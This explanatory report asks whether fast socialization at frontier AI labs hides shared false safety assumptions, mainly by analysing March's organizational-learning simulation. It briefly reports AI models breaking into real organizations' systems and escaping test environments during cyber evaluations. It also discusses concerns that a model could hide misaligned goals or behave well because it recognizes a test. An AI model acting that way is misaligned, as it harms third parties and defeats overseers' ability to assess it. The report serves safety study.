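# Does Fast Cultural Socialization at AI Labs Make Safety Blind Spots Harder to Detect?

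## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Organizational socialization is the process by which a newcomer takes on an organization's beliefs, habits and values. Employers generally want it to go fast. *How Do We Get New Entrants 'On Board'?*, a textbook chapter by Ellis and Bauer (2017), lists getting new staff up to speed quickly among an organization's key functions. But the organization theorist James March (1991) argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that an organization that teaches newcomers its beliefs quickly can lose the knowledge they bring before learning from it. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), may be losing such knowledge in their safety teams, where a wrong belief that everyone shares could go unnoticed until it does damage.

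Suppose an engineer joins such a team to help run hacking tests. In a common form of the test, the model has to attack a fictional company's network and bring back a hidden piece of text. Everyone on the team assumes that the test network has no connection to the internet, so nobody watches for traffic leaving it. The engineer spent several years securing corporate networks, has seen more than one "isolated" network turn out to have an open route, and asks who last checked this one. Within a few weeks, the engineer and the team agree. Perhaps a colleague ran the check and the team changed its view. Or perhaps the engineer heard that an experienced partner had built the environment, saw that hundreds of runs had passed without trouble, and accepted the assumption.

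The team now agrees, whether or not the network was sealed all along. If it was, the engineer's change of mind is ordinary learning and a good thing. If it wasn't, the team has lost the only person who had a reason to look, and can't tell that it has.

The engineer is invented, but people have made the same assumption in practice. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during tests of this kind. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that supplied the test environment knew. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in tests by the same partner. It attributed the original three to a misunderstanding between itself and the partner, and its account doesn't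 mention a newcomer who doubted the assumption. The incidents illustrate the kind of assumption at issue, but they aren't evidence either way on whether socialization hides such assumptions.

### What safety teams do, and what their conclusions rest on

In this report, a safety team means the lab staff who test models for dangerous behavior, design safeguards or judge whether the lab may release a model. They often work in several groups, which change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team.

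The work itself is easier to define. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the duties of the head of preparedness OpenAI was seeking included developing threat models (accounts of how an AI model could cause harm), running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds. Anthropic tests for deception, jailbreaking (getting a model to drop its restrictions), unplanned abilities and misuse such as fraud, and it brings in outside experts and evaluators. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a risk assessment can also draw on outside research, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.

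The team has to judge from all this whether the model is safe to release. A test shows that the model did not do the dangerous thing in a particular setting, given particular instructions. To conclude that the model is safe to release, the team needs further assumptions. The setting must work the way its builders describe. The model must have used its full ability, since a test of ability measures little otherwise, and it must not have behaved well merely because it recognized a test. The test must resemble the situations in which people will use the model. The list of dangers that the team tests for must have no important gap. An ordinary test checks none of these assumptions. The team can design a further test for any one of them, but that test will have assumptions of its own, and at some point the staff stop testing and rely on what they believe.

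METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines one such argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument rested on four general claims, including that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but was uncertain whether the model could hide its goals. It also thought the assessment might be weaker than it looked because a model may detect that it is being tested. METR further objected that the main evidence for a limit on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic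 employees.

The staff survey is the most telling item for this question because it records what staff believe. If they share a mistaken belief about what the model can do, the mistake will appear in the results as a finding.

This kind of dependence can extend through a whole document. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) highlighted Anthropic's acknowledgment that many of the claims in its August 2026 risk report would fail if the first were false. The first claim was that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

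### Blind spots, the code, socialization and fit

A blind spot is a false assumption about a model's safety that nearly everyone responsible shares and nobody is checking. An error that somebody is already investigating doesn't count, and neither does an open worry, such as METR's concern about models that can tell a test from real use. An assumption can still be a blind spot if an engineer doubts it, as long as nobody is checking it.

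Some blind spots are false statements, like the one about internet access, and others are omissions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later wrote that its first risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed at the time from very low to low. An omission from a list of risks is harder to catch by rereading the list than a false statement is. By definition, nobody can name a current blind spot of their own, only a former one, because noticing it makes it a known problem.

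The organizational code is March's term for the beliefs that an organization treats as settled. It is found in rules, documents and routines, and in the explanations that established staff give to new staff. At a lab, it would include the standard prompt for a test, the template for a risk report and the list of threats that the team tests against. In the Anthropic incidents, the belief that the environment was sealed was written into the prompt itself. A belief can remain in the code after the person who first held it has left.

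*Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977) defines socialization as the process by which a person acquires "the social knowledge and skills necessary to assume an organizational role", a definition Ellis and Bauer quote. They add that socialization goes well beyond the technical side of a job and includes learning the unwritten norms for how to behave and finding a place in the organization's social life. They say that moving from outsider to insider takes about a year and that the first 30 to 90 days are especially important.

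"Fast" socialization here means that a newcomer who disagrees with the code on some point soon comes to agree with it. This is different from learning the tools quickly, since an engineer can do useful work in the first week and still doubt the test network in the sixth month.

A dissenter is a member whose belief on some point differs from the code's, whether or not the member speaks up. An engineer who still has a doubt but has stopped mentioning it is therefore a dissenter. To a manager, this engineer looks much the same as one who has truly changed their mind, but the difference matters because the engineer can still raise a private doubt if someone asks the right question later. Ellis and Bauer discuss a "dark side" of socialization, in which newcomers take up unethical or counterproductive habits to get along. A blind spot can survive without such habits, even when everyone involved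 is honest and careful.

Cultural fit means how closely a candidate's values, beliefs or manner match those already common in the organization. This definition is broad because people use the phrase for different things. In *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, a study of elite professional service firms, Rivera (2012) looked at shared tastes, experiences, leisure pursuits and styles of self-presentation. Elsewhere Rivera writes that the term became common in the 1980s, when it meant fit with an organization, and that in many companies it has come to mean personal and social fit with individual employees. *Two-Sided Cultural Fit*, a study of a midsized technology firm, distinguishes sharing an organization's prevailing values from implicitly understanding its values and norms, which a person can do without sharing those values.

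A candidate could fit in all of these senses and still disagree with the team about facts, for example by suspecting that the test network is open. Hiring for fit may also narrow the range of factual beliefs on a team, if people with similar backgrounds have learned similar things, but that separate claim needs its own support.

### Shared values and shared factual beliefs

Much of the disagreement about whether a strong culture is good for safety comes from confusing shared values with shared factual beliefs. Values include the view that safety matters, or that a release should wait until the tests are finished. Staff may also agree that a particular test would catch a problem, or that the current model can't yet do some dangerous thing, but these are factual beliefs, and evidence can prove them wrong. A lab has good reason to want everyone to share the values. It also needs some people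 who doubt the factual beliefs, because someone who is certain that a test works has little reason to check it, however much they care about safety.

In practice, the same colleagues teach a newcomer that containment matters and that the existing containment works, in the same weeks and often through the same documents. "We take containment seriously" expresses a commitment, but anyone who hears it will also infer that the containment works. Asking whether it does can then sound like questioning the team's seriousness, which makes the question more awkward to ask.

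Risk ratings also mix questions of fact with value judgments. Readers can take a phrase like "very low" as an estimate of how likely a model is to contribute to a disaster, or as a judgment that this likelihood is low enough to go ahead. A newcomer who objects to the rating may be disputing the estimate or the judgment, and the team will need to find out which before it can answer.

Disagreement about facts also has drawbacks. A team that reopened every settled question whenever somebody joined would finish very few tests, and most of what the code contains is presumably right. March says explicitly that new recruits know less, on average, than the people they replace. The lab therefore just needs doubts to last long enough for someone to check the ones worth checking.

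### The hypothesis and its rival

The claim that fast socialization makes blind spots harder to detect is a causal chain with four links:

1. Newcomers bring beliefs about models and tests that differ from the team's.
2. Some of these beliefs are right where the team's are wrong.
3. Fast socialization removes them before the team has learned from them.
4. The lab therefore misses errors that it would otherwise have caught.

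The conclusion depends on every step of the argument. Newcomers might differ little from the team when they arrive if a lab recruits from the same few university groups and companies that trained its current staff. Their differing beliefs must also sometimes be right, but March's argument doesn't require recruits to be wiser than the old-timers. Their knowledge only has to overlap less with the code and be "occasionally better".

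Socialization removes those beliefs too early if people change their minds before the team looks into what they said. If a colleague had run the engineer's check in the first week, it would hardly matter how soon afterwards the engineer came to think like everyone else. A lab could in principle fix the problem by socializing people more slowly or by following up on their doubts more quickly.

A lab can also find missed errors in other ways. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a test environment prompted Anthropic to begin the review that uncovered Anthropic's own open test network. Losing the newcomer's doubt matters little if outside events or reviewers would soon expose an error anyway, but it is a serious loss if they would expose the error only after a model had done harm.

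The question is whether errors become harder to detect, which is separate from how many errors a lab makes. In March's model, the organizational code is consistently closer to the truth than the average individual, so a recruit who adopts it quickly usually becomes more accurate. At least for a while, a lab with fast socialization could hold fewer false beliefs than a competitor with slower socialization and still be worse at finding the ones it has.

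The rival hypothesis is that a strong shared safety culture makes people more likely to notice and report problems, so a lab that brings newcomers into that culture quickly will have fewer blind spots. Both hypotheses can be true of the same person. The first weeks at a lab could teach the engineer to speak up about anything that looks wrong, but also to see nothing wrong with the test network.

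## How fast socialization can lock in a wrong belief

One step in that chain, in which newcomers change their minds before the team has learned from them, depends directly on speed. March studied this step with a computer simulation, which shows that a few simple rules about who learns from whom can cause a loss of knowledge, even if nobody lies or hides a doubt. It can't show that labs lose knowledge in this way, because its members are lists of numbers and it uses no data from any real organization.

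### The rules of the model

The simulation represents reality as 30 questions, each with a true answer of 1 or −1 that the program picks at random at the start of a run. At a lab, one question might be whether the test network is sealed, and another whether the model can recognize a test. Each of the organization's 50 members begins with a random answer to every question, equally likely to be 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no view. The code has its own list of 30 answers, which all begin at 0, as they would for a new team that has written nothing down.

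Time passes in periods, and in each period members learn from the code while the code learns from members.

In each period, wherever the code's answer differs from a member's, the member switches to the code's answer with probability p, the socialization rate (March writes p1). Nine in ten such disagreements disappear in a single period when p = 0.9, compared with one in ten when p = 0.1. Where the code has no answer, members keep whatever answer they had. The chance of switching doesn't depend on which answer is right, so a member is as likely to give up a true belief as a false one.

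The code learns only from members who are better informed than it is, meaning that their answers match reality on more of the questions. On each question, what counts is the majority view within this group. If the code already holds that view, it stays the same. If it doesn't, the probability that it stays the same anyway is

(1 − q)^k

where q is the code learning rate (March's p2) and k is the number of people in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree with it.

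Suppose the code lists the test network as sealed when it is open, and eight members are better informed than the code overall. Six of them think the network is open and two think it is sealed, so k = 4. If q is 0.5, the code has a 6 percent chance of keeping its error for another period. If q is 0.1, the chance is 66 percent. If the eight split five to three instead, k is 2 and the chances rise to 25 and 81 percent. The code therefore changes faster when the better-informed members agree with each other.

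The model leaves out two things that any real team has: direct learning between members and observation of reality. Members learn from one another only through the code, and the engineer who doubts the network can't test it. Knowledge grows only by copying. The code copies the better-informed members, the members copy the code, and both copy false beliefs along with true ones.

March describes knowledge as the proportion of reality that a set of beliefs represents correctly. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, rebuilt the model with access to the original program and gives a formula for the score. It is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers, divided by the total number of questions, including those on which there is no view. Random answers score about 0 and a perfect set scores 1. An organization that has a view on all 30 questions and scores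 0.8 has 27 right answers and three wrong ones.

Chance affects every run, so March ran the program 80 times for each setting. The exact scores depend on the number of questions and members, but March reports that the patterns don't. Rodan, who tried 30 and 50 of each, found that more questions lowered the score and more members raised it.

### Why everyone ends up agreeing

Each change of belief in the model brings a member and the code closer together. If nobody joins or leaves and reality stays fixed, no new disagreements arise. In March's account, the members' beliefs and the code eventually match on every question, and the organization stays in that equilibrium because no member has more accurate beliefs from which the code could be updated.

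The shared answers can be false, even though some member almost certainly had the right answer to each question at the start. Each member has a one-in-three chance of starting out right on a given question, so about 17 of the 50 do. The chance that nobody starts out right on at least one of the 30 questions is roughly one in twenty million. Practically every false belief at equilibrium is therefore one that some member could once have corrected. This result depends on the random starting beliefs. A real team whose members all trained in the same place might never have had the right answer.

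The right answers disappear faster when p is higher. Suppose the code has settled on the wrong view of a question while 17 members hold the right one, and that the code doesn't change for now. With p = 0.9, on average fewer than two of the 17 still hold the right view after one period, and most likely none do after two. With p = 0.1, about 15 still hold it after one period and about six after ten. Once the last of them has switched, the right answer is gone from the organization, and the rules provide no way to rediscover it.

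### What slow socialization gains

March compared socialization rates from 0.1 to 0.9, first giving every member the same rate. Slower socialization led to more knowledge at equilibrium, especially when the code learned quickly, and that combination gave by far the best result. This is because the code can only learn from members whose beliefs differ from its own, so each member who adopts its beliefs is one fewer possible source of correction.

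The differences are moderate. March plots the scores at equilibrium on a scale from 0.70 to 1.00. By Rodan's formula, a score of 0.70 would mean that the organization was right on about 85 percent of the questions and wrong on four or five of the 30. An organization with fast socialization still ends up knowing far more than its members did at the start, but it has stopped improving, and nobody inside it disagrees with its wrong answers.

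Socialization can also be too slow. Mitomi and Takahashi (2015), in *A Missing Piece of Mutual Learning Model of March (1991)*, point out that March left out both ends of the range of socialization rates. When they filled in the missing rates, they found that average knowledge peaks at a certain rate, and that an organization often gets stuck when learning is very slow.

Under these rules, an organization could get stuck if p is zero, because its members never learn anything. The code improves for a while by pooling what the best-informed members know, but it soon outscores all of them and has nobody left to learn from. An engineer who is right about the network but has picked up little else from the team doesn't count as better informed than the code, and so has no influence on it. In the model, then, a dissenter can correct the code only after being socialized enough to absorb much of what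 it has right, while still disagreeing where it is wrong.

The result itself is also disputed. Takahashi (1998), in *Organizational Routine and Intraorganizational Ecology*, argues that the model has fatal defects, and that March mistook organizations that got stuck before reaching equilibrium for ones that had reached it, and so drew the opposite of the right conclusion. Rodan, however, reproduced March's results and also found that faster socialization reduces learning when hardly anyone leaves. The direction of the effect seems reasonably secure for the rates March tested, but it shouldn't be extended to extreme rates.

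### One dissenter who is right

With 30 questions and 50 members, it is hard to see exactly how the two learning rates trade off. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (Jo, 2024) reduces the model to a single question with two possible answers, so that it can be solved with algebra. Each member is either right or wrong. If the code is wrong, any member who is right counts as better informed. As long as there is at least one such member, the code adopts the right answer with probability q per period, regardless of how many there are. If the code is right, it never changes.

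Jo's simplest case closely resembles that of the engineer and the test network. The code is wrong, and so is every member except one. In each period there are three possibilities:

- The code adopts the dissenter's view. This has probability q. The code is then right for good, and in time all the members adopt the truth from it.
- The code doesn't change, and the dissenter adopts its view. This has probability p(1 − q). Everyone is now wrong, and nothing can change that.
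- Neither changes. This has probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and the next period starts from the same position.

Let L be the probability that the code ever learns the truth. Either it learns in the first period, or nothing changes and it faces the same chance L again:

L = q + (1 − p)(1 − q)L

Moving the terms in L to one side gives L(p + q − pq) = q, and therefore

L = q / (p + q − pq)

The formula doesn't include the number of other members, because they are all wrong and contribute nothing. Jo checked the formula against 10,000 simulated runs for each pair of rates, with 40 members, and it agreed well with the simulations.

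For a range of rates, the formula gives these probabilities that the truth survives:

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| q = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

When the code learns at a rate of q = 0.5, an organization with slow socialization (p = 0.1) has a 91 percent chance of discovering its error. With fast socialization (p = 0.9), the chance falls to 53 percent. If socialization is fast and the code learns slowly (q = 0.1), the chance is only 11 percent, so the organization will very likely settle on the false belief. If the code learns quickly (q = 0.9), the chance returns to 91 percent, even with fast socialization. In this model, a lab that learns quickly from its members can socialize newcomers quickly and still be likely to discover its errors.

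The two 91 percent figures are exactly equal because the odds of the truth surviving are q to p(1 − q). Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the chance of losing the dissenter by nine, so q/(1 − q) must also rise ninefold to compensate, and it does, from 1 at q = 0.5 to 9 at q = 0.9. If both rates are small, the chance of the truth surviving is close to q/(p + q), which depends only on how fast the code learns relative to the dissenter. Newcomers therefore need to keep their doubts longer at a lab that takes a month to look into a doubt than at one that takes a day.

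The chance that the code learns in the first period is q, whatever p is. The code and the dissenter update at the same time, so the code can still adopt the view the dissenter held at the start of the period, even if the dissenter gives it up during that period. Fast socialization reduces the code's chances of learning later. With q = 0.5, the later periods add 41 percentage points to the first period's 50 percent chance when p is 0.1, but fewer than three when p is 0.9.

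This depends heavily on the order of events. If the dissenter had to get through a period of socialization before the code had a chance to learn, the formula would have an extra factor of (1 − p). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the chance of correcting the error would fall from 53 percent to about 5 percent. With p = 0.1, it would fall only from 91 to 82 percent. So when newcomers' doubts disappear quickly, it matters a great deal whether anyone asks about them at the beginning.

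Jo explains that fast socialization (a high p) spreads the code's view whether it is right or wrong. If the code is right, people only agree on the truth sooner than they would have anyway, but if it is wrong, they are more likely to agree permanently on a falsehood. The outcome therefore depends on how readily people accept the code's mistakes, and a team could accept the code's true beliefs very quickly without raising this risk.

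The percentages assume that the code is wrong and that exactly one person knows better. They don't measure how often a safety team is in that position. Jo also looked at a more mixed starting point, in which half of the 40 members were right and the code was equally likely to be right or wrong. Final knowledge again fell with p and rose with q.

### When the code copies mistakes

The finding that good listening makes up for fast socialization doesn't hold in March's original model. March found that when socialization is fast, the organization ends up knowing more if its code learns slowly.

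The models differ because Jo's code can only learn true things. With a single question, any member who is better informed than the code must be right about that question. But a member can be better informed than the code across 30 questions and still be wrong about the network. If most of the better-informed members share that mistake, the code will copy it, even if the code was right before.

In the first period of a run in March's model, the code starts out blank and learns from the members who have slightly more right answers than wrong ones, about 23 of the 50. Their majority view is right on roughly three-quarters of the questions and wrong on nearly a fifth, with ties on the rest, if members with no view don't count towards the majority, as in Rodan's version of the rule. A code with q = 0.9 adopts nearly all of these answers at once, including about five that are false. If p is also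 0.9, nine in ten of the members who knew better on those questions switch to the false answer in the following period. If p is 0.1, nine in ten of them keep their view, which gives the code time to correct itself.

A slow-learning code is more selective. When q is 0.1, it has a 10 percent chance of adopting a view with a majority of one, but a 57 percent chance if the majority is eight. It therefore tends to adopt broadly supported views first, and in this setting those are more likely to be true. When q is 0.9, the code has a 90 percent chance of adopting a view even with a majority of one.

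Which model better fits a safety team probably depends on the kind of belief. An engineer can check whether a test network has an open route to the internet. If the team investigates a doubt about this and changes its documents only when the doubt proves justified, the code takes in almost only true beliefs, much as in Jo's model. Faster follow-up then has almost no downside. But nobody can yet run a simple check for whether an AI model is hiding its goals, so on questions like that a team has to rely more on the judgment of people who seem well informed. For example, acting faster on the answers to the staff survey that METR criticized would also spread any shared mistake faster.

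So listening well can make fast socialization safe only if the lab also checks what it hears. A lab that simply defers to its most respected staff may have a high q in March's sense and still be no better protected against locking in a wrong belief.

### Fast and slow learners together

An organization can socialize its members at different speeds. March also simulated mixed groups in which some members had a socialization rate of 0.9 and the others 0.1, with the code learning at 0.5. A larger share of fast learners still led to less knowledge at equilibrium. But at any given average rate, a mixed group did better than a uniform one. For example, a group of half fast and half slow learners did better than one in which everyone's rate was 0.5.

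Jo's version helps to explain why. Suppose that two members are right while everyone else and the code are wrong, and that q is 0.5. If both dissenters have a rate of 0.5, the chance that both switch in the first period is 25 percent. If one has a rate of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the chance is 9 percent. Over the whole run, the uniform pair has a 76 percent chance of correcting the code, and the mixed pair has a 91 percent chance. The slow learner alone would have a 91 percent chance, and the fast learner adds less than half a percentage point.

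Fast learners get more of the benefit, however. March measured what each group knew after 20 periods, before the organization reached equilibrium. The fast learners knew more, although the slow learners had done more to improve the code. When the code picks up a truth that a slow learner has preserved, a fast learner who was wrong adopts it after about one period on average, while another slow learner takes ten. Jo found the same pattern in the simplified model after three periods.

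Fast learners gain from having slow learners around, but slow learners gain nothing from fast ones before equilibrium. March observes that people have no obvious reason to learn slowly while everyone around them is learning quickly, so an organization that leaves the choice to its members may end up with too few slow learners. An engineer on a safety team would face a similar choice. Accepting the team's view is usually better for the engineer, because the team is usually right, but the harm from losing a dissenter falls mainly on the team.

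### What slow socialization costs

Slow learners hold on to their false beliefs as well as their true ones. Suppose the code is right about a hazard and a group of new members is wrong about it. With p = 0.9, only 1 percent of them are still wrong after two periods, but with p = 0.1, 35 percent are still wrong after ten. If they run tests in the meantime, their mistakes can do harm, and they could well miss dangers the team already knows about. The team also takes longer to agree, and people who disagree about what a test shows will find it harder to act on the result.

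Even when the code begins with an error, slow socialization takes time to help, because corrections to the code also reach members slowly. In Jo's case of a single dissenter, with q = 0.5, an average of 52 percent of the members who started out wrong hold the right belief after three periods if socialization is fast (p = 0.9), but only 12 percent do if it is slow (p = 0.1). The slow group doesn't overtake the fast one until the eleventh period. In the long run, 91 percent of its initially wrong members hold the right belief, compared with 53 percent in the fast group.

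A safety team deciding on a release in the third period would thus have more well-informed members if it socialized them quickly, but it would also be more likely to stay wrong forever. March and Jo don't define how long a period lasts, so we can't use their models to tell whether a lab's next release would fall before or after the crossover.

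## Which assumptions the result depends on

Other researchers have since rebuilt March's program and changed its rules. Slow socialization still has an advantage when the program is rebuilt faithfully, but under some other rules the advantage disappears or reverses. A few of those rules describe a real safety team better than March's do.

### Rebuilding the program

Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, found that March's published description differed from the program that produced his results. Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, reports that the pair first wrote a new program from the article alone, and that its graphs didn't match March's. They then obtained the original program from March and found three features that the article either left out or described differently. Chanda doesn't list the three, but says that March's findings became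 more pronounced without them.

In *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018) also rebuilt the model from the article, without the undocumented features, and ran each setting 10,000 times instead of 80. Slow socialization again led to more knowledge at equilibrium, especially when the code learned quickly. When about seven-eighths of the members were fast learners (p = 0.9) and the rest were slow (p = 0.1), the code ended up wrong on about 27 percent of the questions. With the proportions reversed, it was wrong on about 18 percent. On 30 questions, that is eight errors compared with five or six.

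The rebuilt program also ranks members differently than Rodan's does. Rodan ranks a member with more wrong answers than right ones below a code that is still blank. Chanda and colleagues count only right answers, so every member outranks a blank code, and in the first period the code learns from all 50 members instead of about 23. Slow socialization does better under both rules, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of one program.

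### Members who start out mostly wrong

In March's model, members begin with as many right answers as wrong ones, on average. Chanda and colleagues overwrote 15 percent of each member's answers with false ones, so that members began with about 28 percent of their answers right and 43 percent wrong. This reversed the result. The code ended up right on about 35 percent of the questions when most members learned fast, but on 17 percent when most learned slowly.

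Before members have learned anything from the code, it copies the errors that most of them share. By the second period it is wrong on 84 percent of the questions and right on 7 percent. Even members who know very little then score higher than the code and can pass on their mistakes to it, while better-informed members lose true beliefs by learning from it. Chanda and colleagues explain that slow learners in a mostly fast group lose less because the group settles sooner, so they spend less time learning from a bad code.

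The reversal appears after only about 10 percent of the answers have been overwritten, when members have roughly 30 percent right and 40 percent wrong. But the way the program ranks members may be partly responsible. Under Rodan's formula, only the six or seven of the 50 members with more right answers than wrong would outrank a blank code in the 15 percent case. The code would learn from more accurate members at the start, so the reversal might require a worse-informed group.

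If most of a safety team's staff misunderstood a new kind of model, fast socialization could be the better choice, though in the simulation it still left the organization wrong about most things.

### Members who experiment

Rodan let members acquire beliefs that nobody in the organization held. In each period, a member could replace an answer with a random guess. The member did not find out whether the guess was right, but a correct guess raised the member's overall score and so made the code more likely to learn from that member.

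When members could guess about anything and reality stayed fixed, some guessing helped, but too much did harm because members discarded true beliefs along with false ones. Slow socialization was no longer the best policy. Rodan doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that guessing keeps producing new disagreement, so the organization has less need to preserve old disagreement, and fast socialization spreads correct guesses sooner.

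Rodan also tried restricting members' guesses, either to questions on which they had no view themselves or to questions on which the code had no view. Slow socialization remained important in both cases, and neither kind of guessing helped as much as unrestricted guessing.

The second restriction resembles a lab that runs experiments only on questions it regards as open. With fast socialization, it made guessing practically useless. The code soon contained a belief about almost everything, so even members who tried to guess at every opportunity could do so only about once in 150 attempts. Rodan points out that everyone then explores the same open questions and neglects the same settled ones. Experiments can therefore make up for fast socialization only if people also run them on questions the organization considers closed.

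### Members who learn from each other

Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let members learn directly from one another as well as through the code. They also gave each member a location and made some knowledge tacit, meaning the code couldn't hold it and people could learn it only from each other. They concluded that their results "qualify and extend" March's.

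In *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts* (Walker, 2018), members learned from their neighbors first, and from more distant members once their neighbors had nothing more to teach them. Learning only from neighbors preserved differences of belief, while unrestricted learning from distant members made everyone so alike that learning from the code became unnecessary.

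This changes what a lab would have to slow down, though it doesn't refute the claim that slow socialization is better. Even if a lab postponed formal training for months, conversations with colleagues could still lead the engineer to stop doubting the test network within weeks. Official documents don't override an engineer's tacit sense that a log file "looks wrong", because they don't cover it. But it can't be used to correct them either, and the lab loses it when the engineer leaves.

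Walker's model simulated an organization of 140 people who learned from colleagues and from the code, and whose beliefs also changed at random. Frequent random changes (a 10 percent chance per belief in each period) did serious damage when there was no code. The same rate of change produced the most knowledge when the code was updated every period and teams were closely connected. This fits Rodan's finding that experiments are most useful where the pressure to conform is strong.

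Walker also objects that comparing organizations at equilibrium ignores what slow learners didn't know before they reached it, and averages knowledge over the whole run instead. This measure is fairer for a safety team that has to decide on releases before then, and it makes slow socialization look less attractive.

The result can also depend on whether people forget. According to Chanda and colleagues, Miller and Martignoni (2016) built a model with no organizational code, in which members learn from each other and sometimes forget. Faster learning between members often led to more diverse beliefs, the opposite of what March's model would suggest. One possible explanation is that a rare belief disappears when its only holder forgets it, but survives if several colleagues have already copied it. For example, if an engineer quickly persuades two colleagues that the network may be open, that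 doubt is less likely to be lost. So fast learning threatens rare beliefs when newcomers learn from the organization, but it can protect them when colleagues also learn quickly from newcomers.

### A model with a single learner

The extensions discussed so far keep March's basic idea that people with different beliefs learn from each other, but Posen and Levinthal (2012) dropped it. Chanda and colleagues describe Posen and Levinthal's model as a single decision-maker facing a row of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. On each turn, the decision-maker can exploit, by playing a machine that has paid well so far, or explore, by trying one that might be better. An even split worked best when the chances stayed the same, but exploiting more was better when they changed more quickly.

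This seems to contradict March, because researchers who use his model usually equate fast socialization with exploitation and slow socialization with exploration. When Chanda and colleagues added change to their rebuilt version of the model, slow socialization still did better than fast at every rate of change they tried, if members started with March's random beliefs.

Chanda and colleagues considered two explanations for the disagreement. The first is how the environment changes. In Posen and Levinthal's model, it stays fixed for a while and then shifts all at once, whereas in March's model, answers change one at a time. But when Chanda and colleagues put sudden shifts into March's model, slow socialization still did better, though by less. The remaining explanation is the number of learners. A lone decision-maker starts out knowing nothing and has to use a turn to get each piece of information.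 An organization in March's model already has 50 sets of beliefs to draw on, and slow socialization keeps them available.

Posen and Levinthal model a lone decision-maker, whom nobody can socialize, so their result is no evidence about how fast a lab should train its newcomers. It is more relevant to how a lab should divide its time between established tests and new ones. The comparison by Chanda and colleagues is also limited, because it covers only 20 periods. They note that over longer periods of change, no mixture of fast and slow learners did much better than acting at random.

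### Recognizing who is right

How well these results apply to a safety team depends on how closely the team resembles March's model. March's program can identify the better-informed members because it contains the true answers. Kavanagh (2011), in *The Lost Experiment in Exploration and Exploitation*, calls this a kind of deus ex machina and asks how a real organization could objectively identify who knows more about something that nobody can observe directly.

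Labs have a partial answer, because staff can earn a reputation by finding bugs or predicting results correctly. But no feedback shows who is right about a blind spot, so the engineer gains no standing from being right about the test network. A good general reputation might not be enough either. If the engineer is one of ten people whom the team regards as well informed, and the other nine think the network is sealed, then under March's majority rule the code won't change as long as the vote stays nine to one.

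Two results suggest that the speed of socialization matters less when an organization can't tell who knows better. Chanda and colleagues found that if the code learned from all members equally, how fast members learned had no effect on what the organization ended up knowing. Kavanagh describes a model by Miller and Lin (2010) in which members could copy the best performer nearby ("pragmatic learners"), the neighbor most like themselves, or the local majority. Miller and Lin concluded that March's trade-off was "a rather unique case associated with pragmatic learners and an uncontrollable environment".

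A safety team is therefore likely to miss blind spots at any speed of socialization, and slower socialization would help less than March's model implies. A doubt that lasts for a year is of little use if nobody can distinguish it from mistaken doubts that last as long. A doubt that somebody can test is an exception, because the engineer who raises it doesn't need a reputation or a majority to convince colleagues.

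### Experiments on settled questions

Safety staff run experiments, whereas the members in March's model never observe reality. This difference weakens the hypothesis more than any other, because a team that can observe reality can rediscover a truth it has lost. Real experiments are also far better than the random guesses in Rodan's model. For example, an engineer who looks for an open route to the internet will usually learn whether there is one.

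If a lab has a 5 percent chance of rechecking each settled assumption in any period, a false one will last 20 periods on average after the last dissenter has given in. In Jo's single-dissenter case with q = 0.5, the chance of losing the truth is still 47 percent under fast socialization and 9 percent under slow socialization, but the loss lasts only until the next check. How much the delay matters depends on what the AI model does in the meantime.

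For a blind spot, however, the chance of a recheck is close to zero, and the team's ordinary tests don't help because they depend on the assumption without checking it.

Rodan suggests asking people to systematically "rediscover" what they and the organization believe they already know. A safety team could give each new engineer a test environment and ask them to find out whether it is sealed, without telling them what the team believes. A team that did this routinely could socialize newcomers quickly with much less risk, at least for assumptions an engineer can check.

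### Assumptions that support one another

In the model, a member's answer to one question doesn't affect their answers to others. Kavanagh objects that real people hold systems of beliefs. A safety team might believe the network is sealed partly because it believes the partner who built it is careful, and hundreds of uneventful runs will seem to confirm both beliefs. An engineer who comes to trust the partner then has a reason to stop doubting the network, even though nobody has said anything new about it. Linked beliefs also make contrary evidence easier to dismiss. A team that is sure the network has no route to the internet is likely to take a record of outside traffic for a logging fault.

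So far, the links strengthen the hypothesis, because a newcomer can give up several doubts at once. They can also hide what a dissenter gets right. Walker describes a variant by Fang, Lee and Schilling (2010) in which members get credit only for getting a whole set of related answers right. Under that rule, an engineer who is right about the network but wrong about the rest of the set looks no better informed than anyone else.

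Once someone finds an error, the links help the team identify what else may be wrong. Learning that one test environment was open gives the team reason to doubt the partner, the other environments the partner built, and any conclusions that relied on them.

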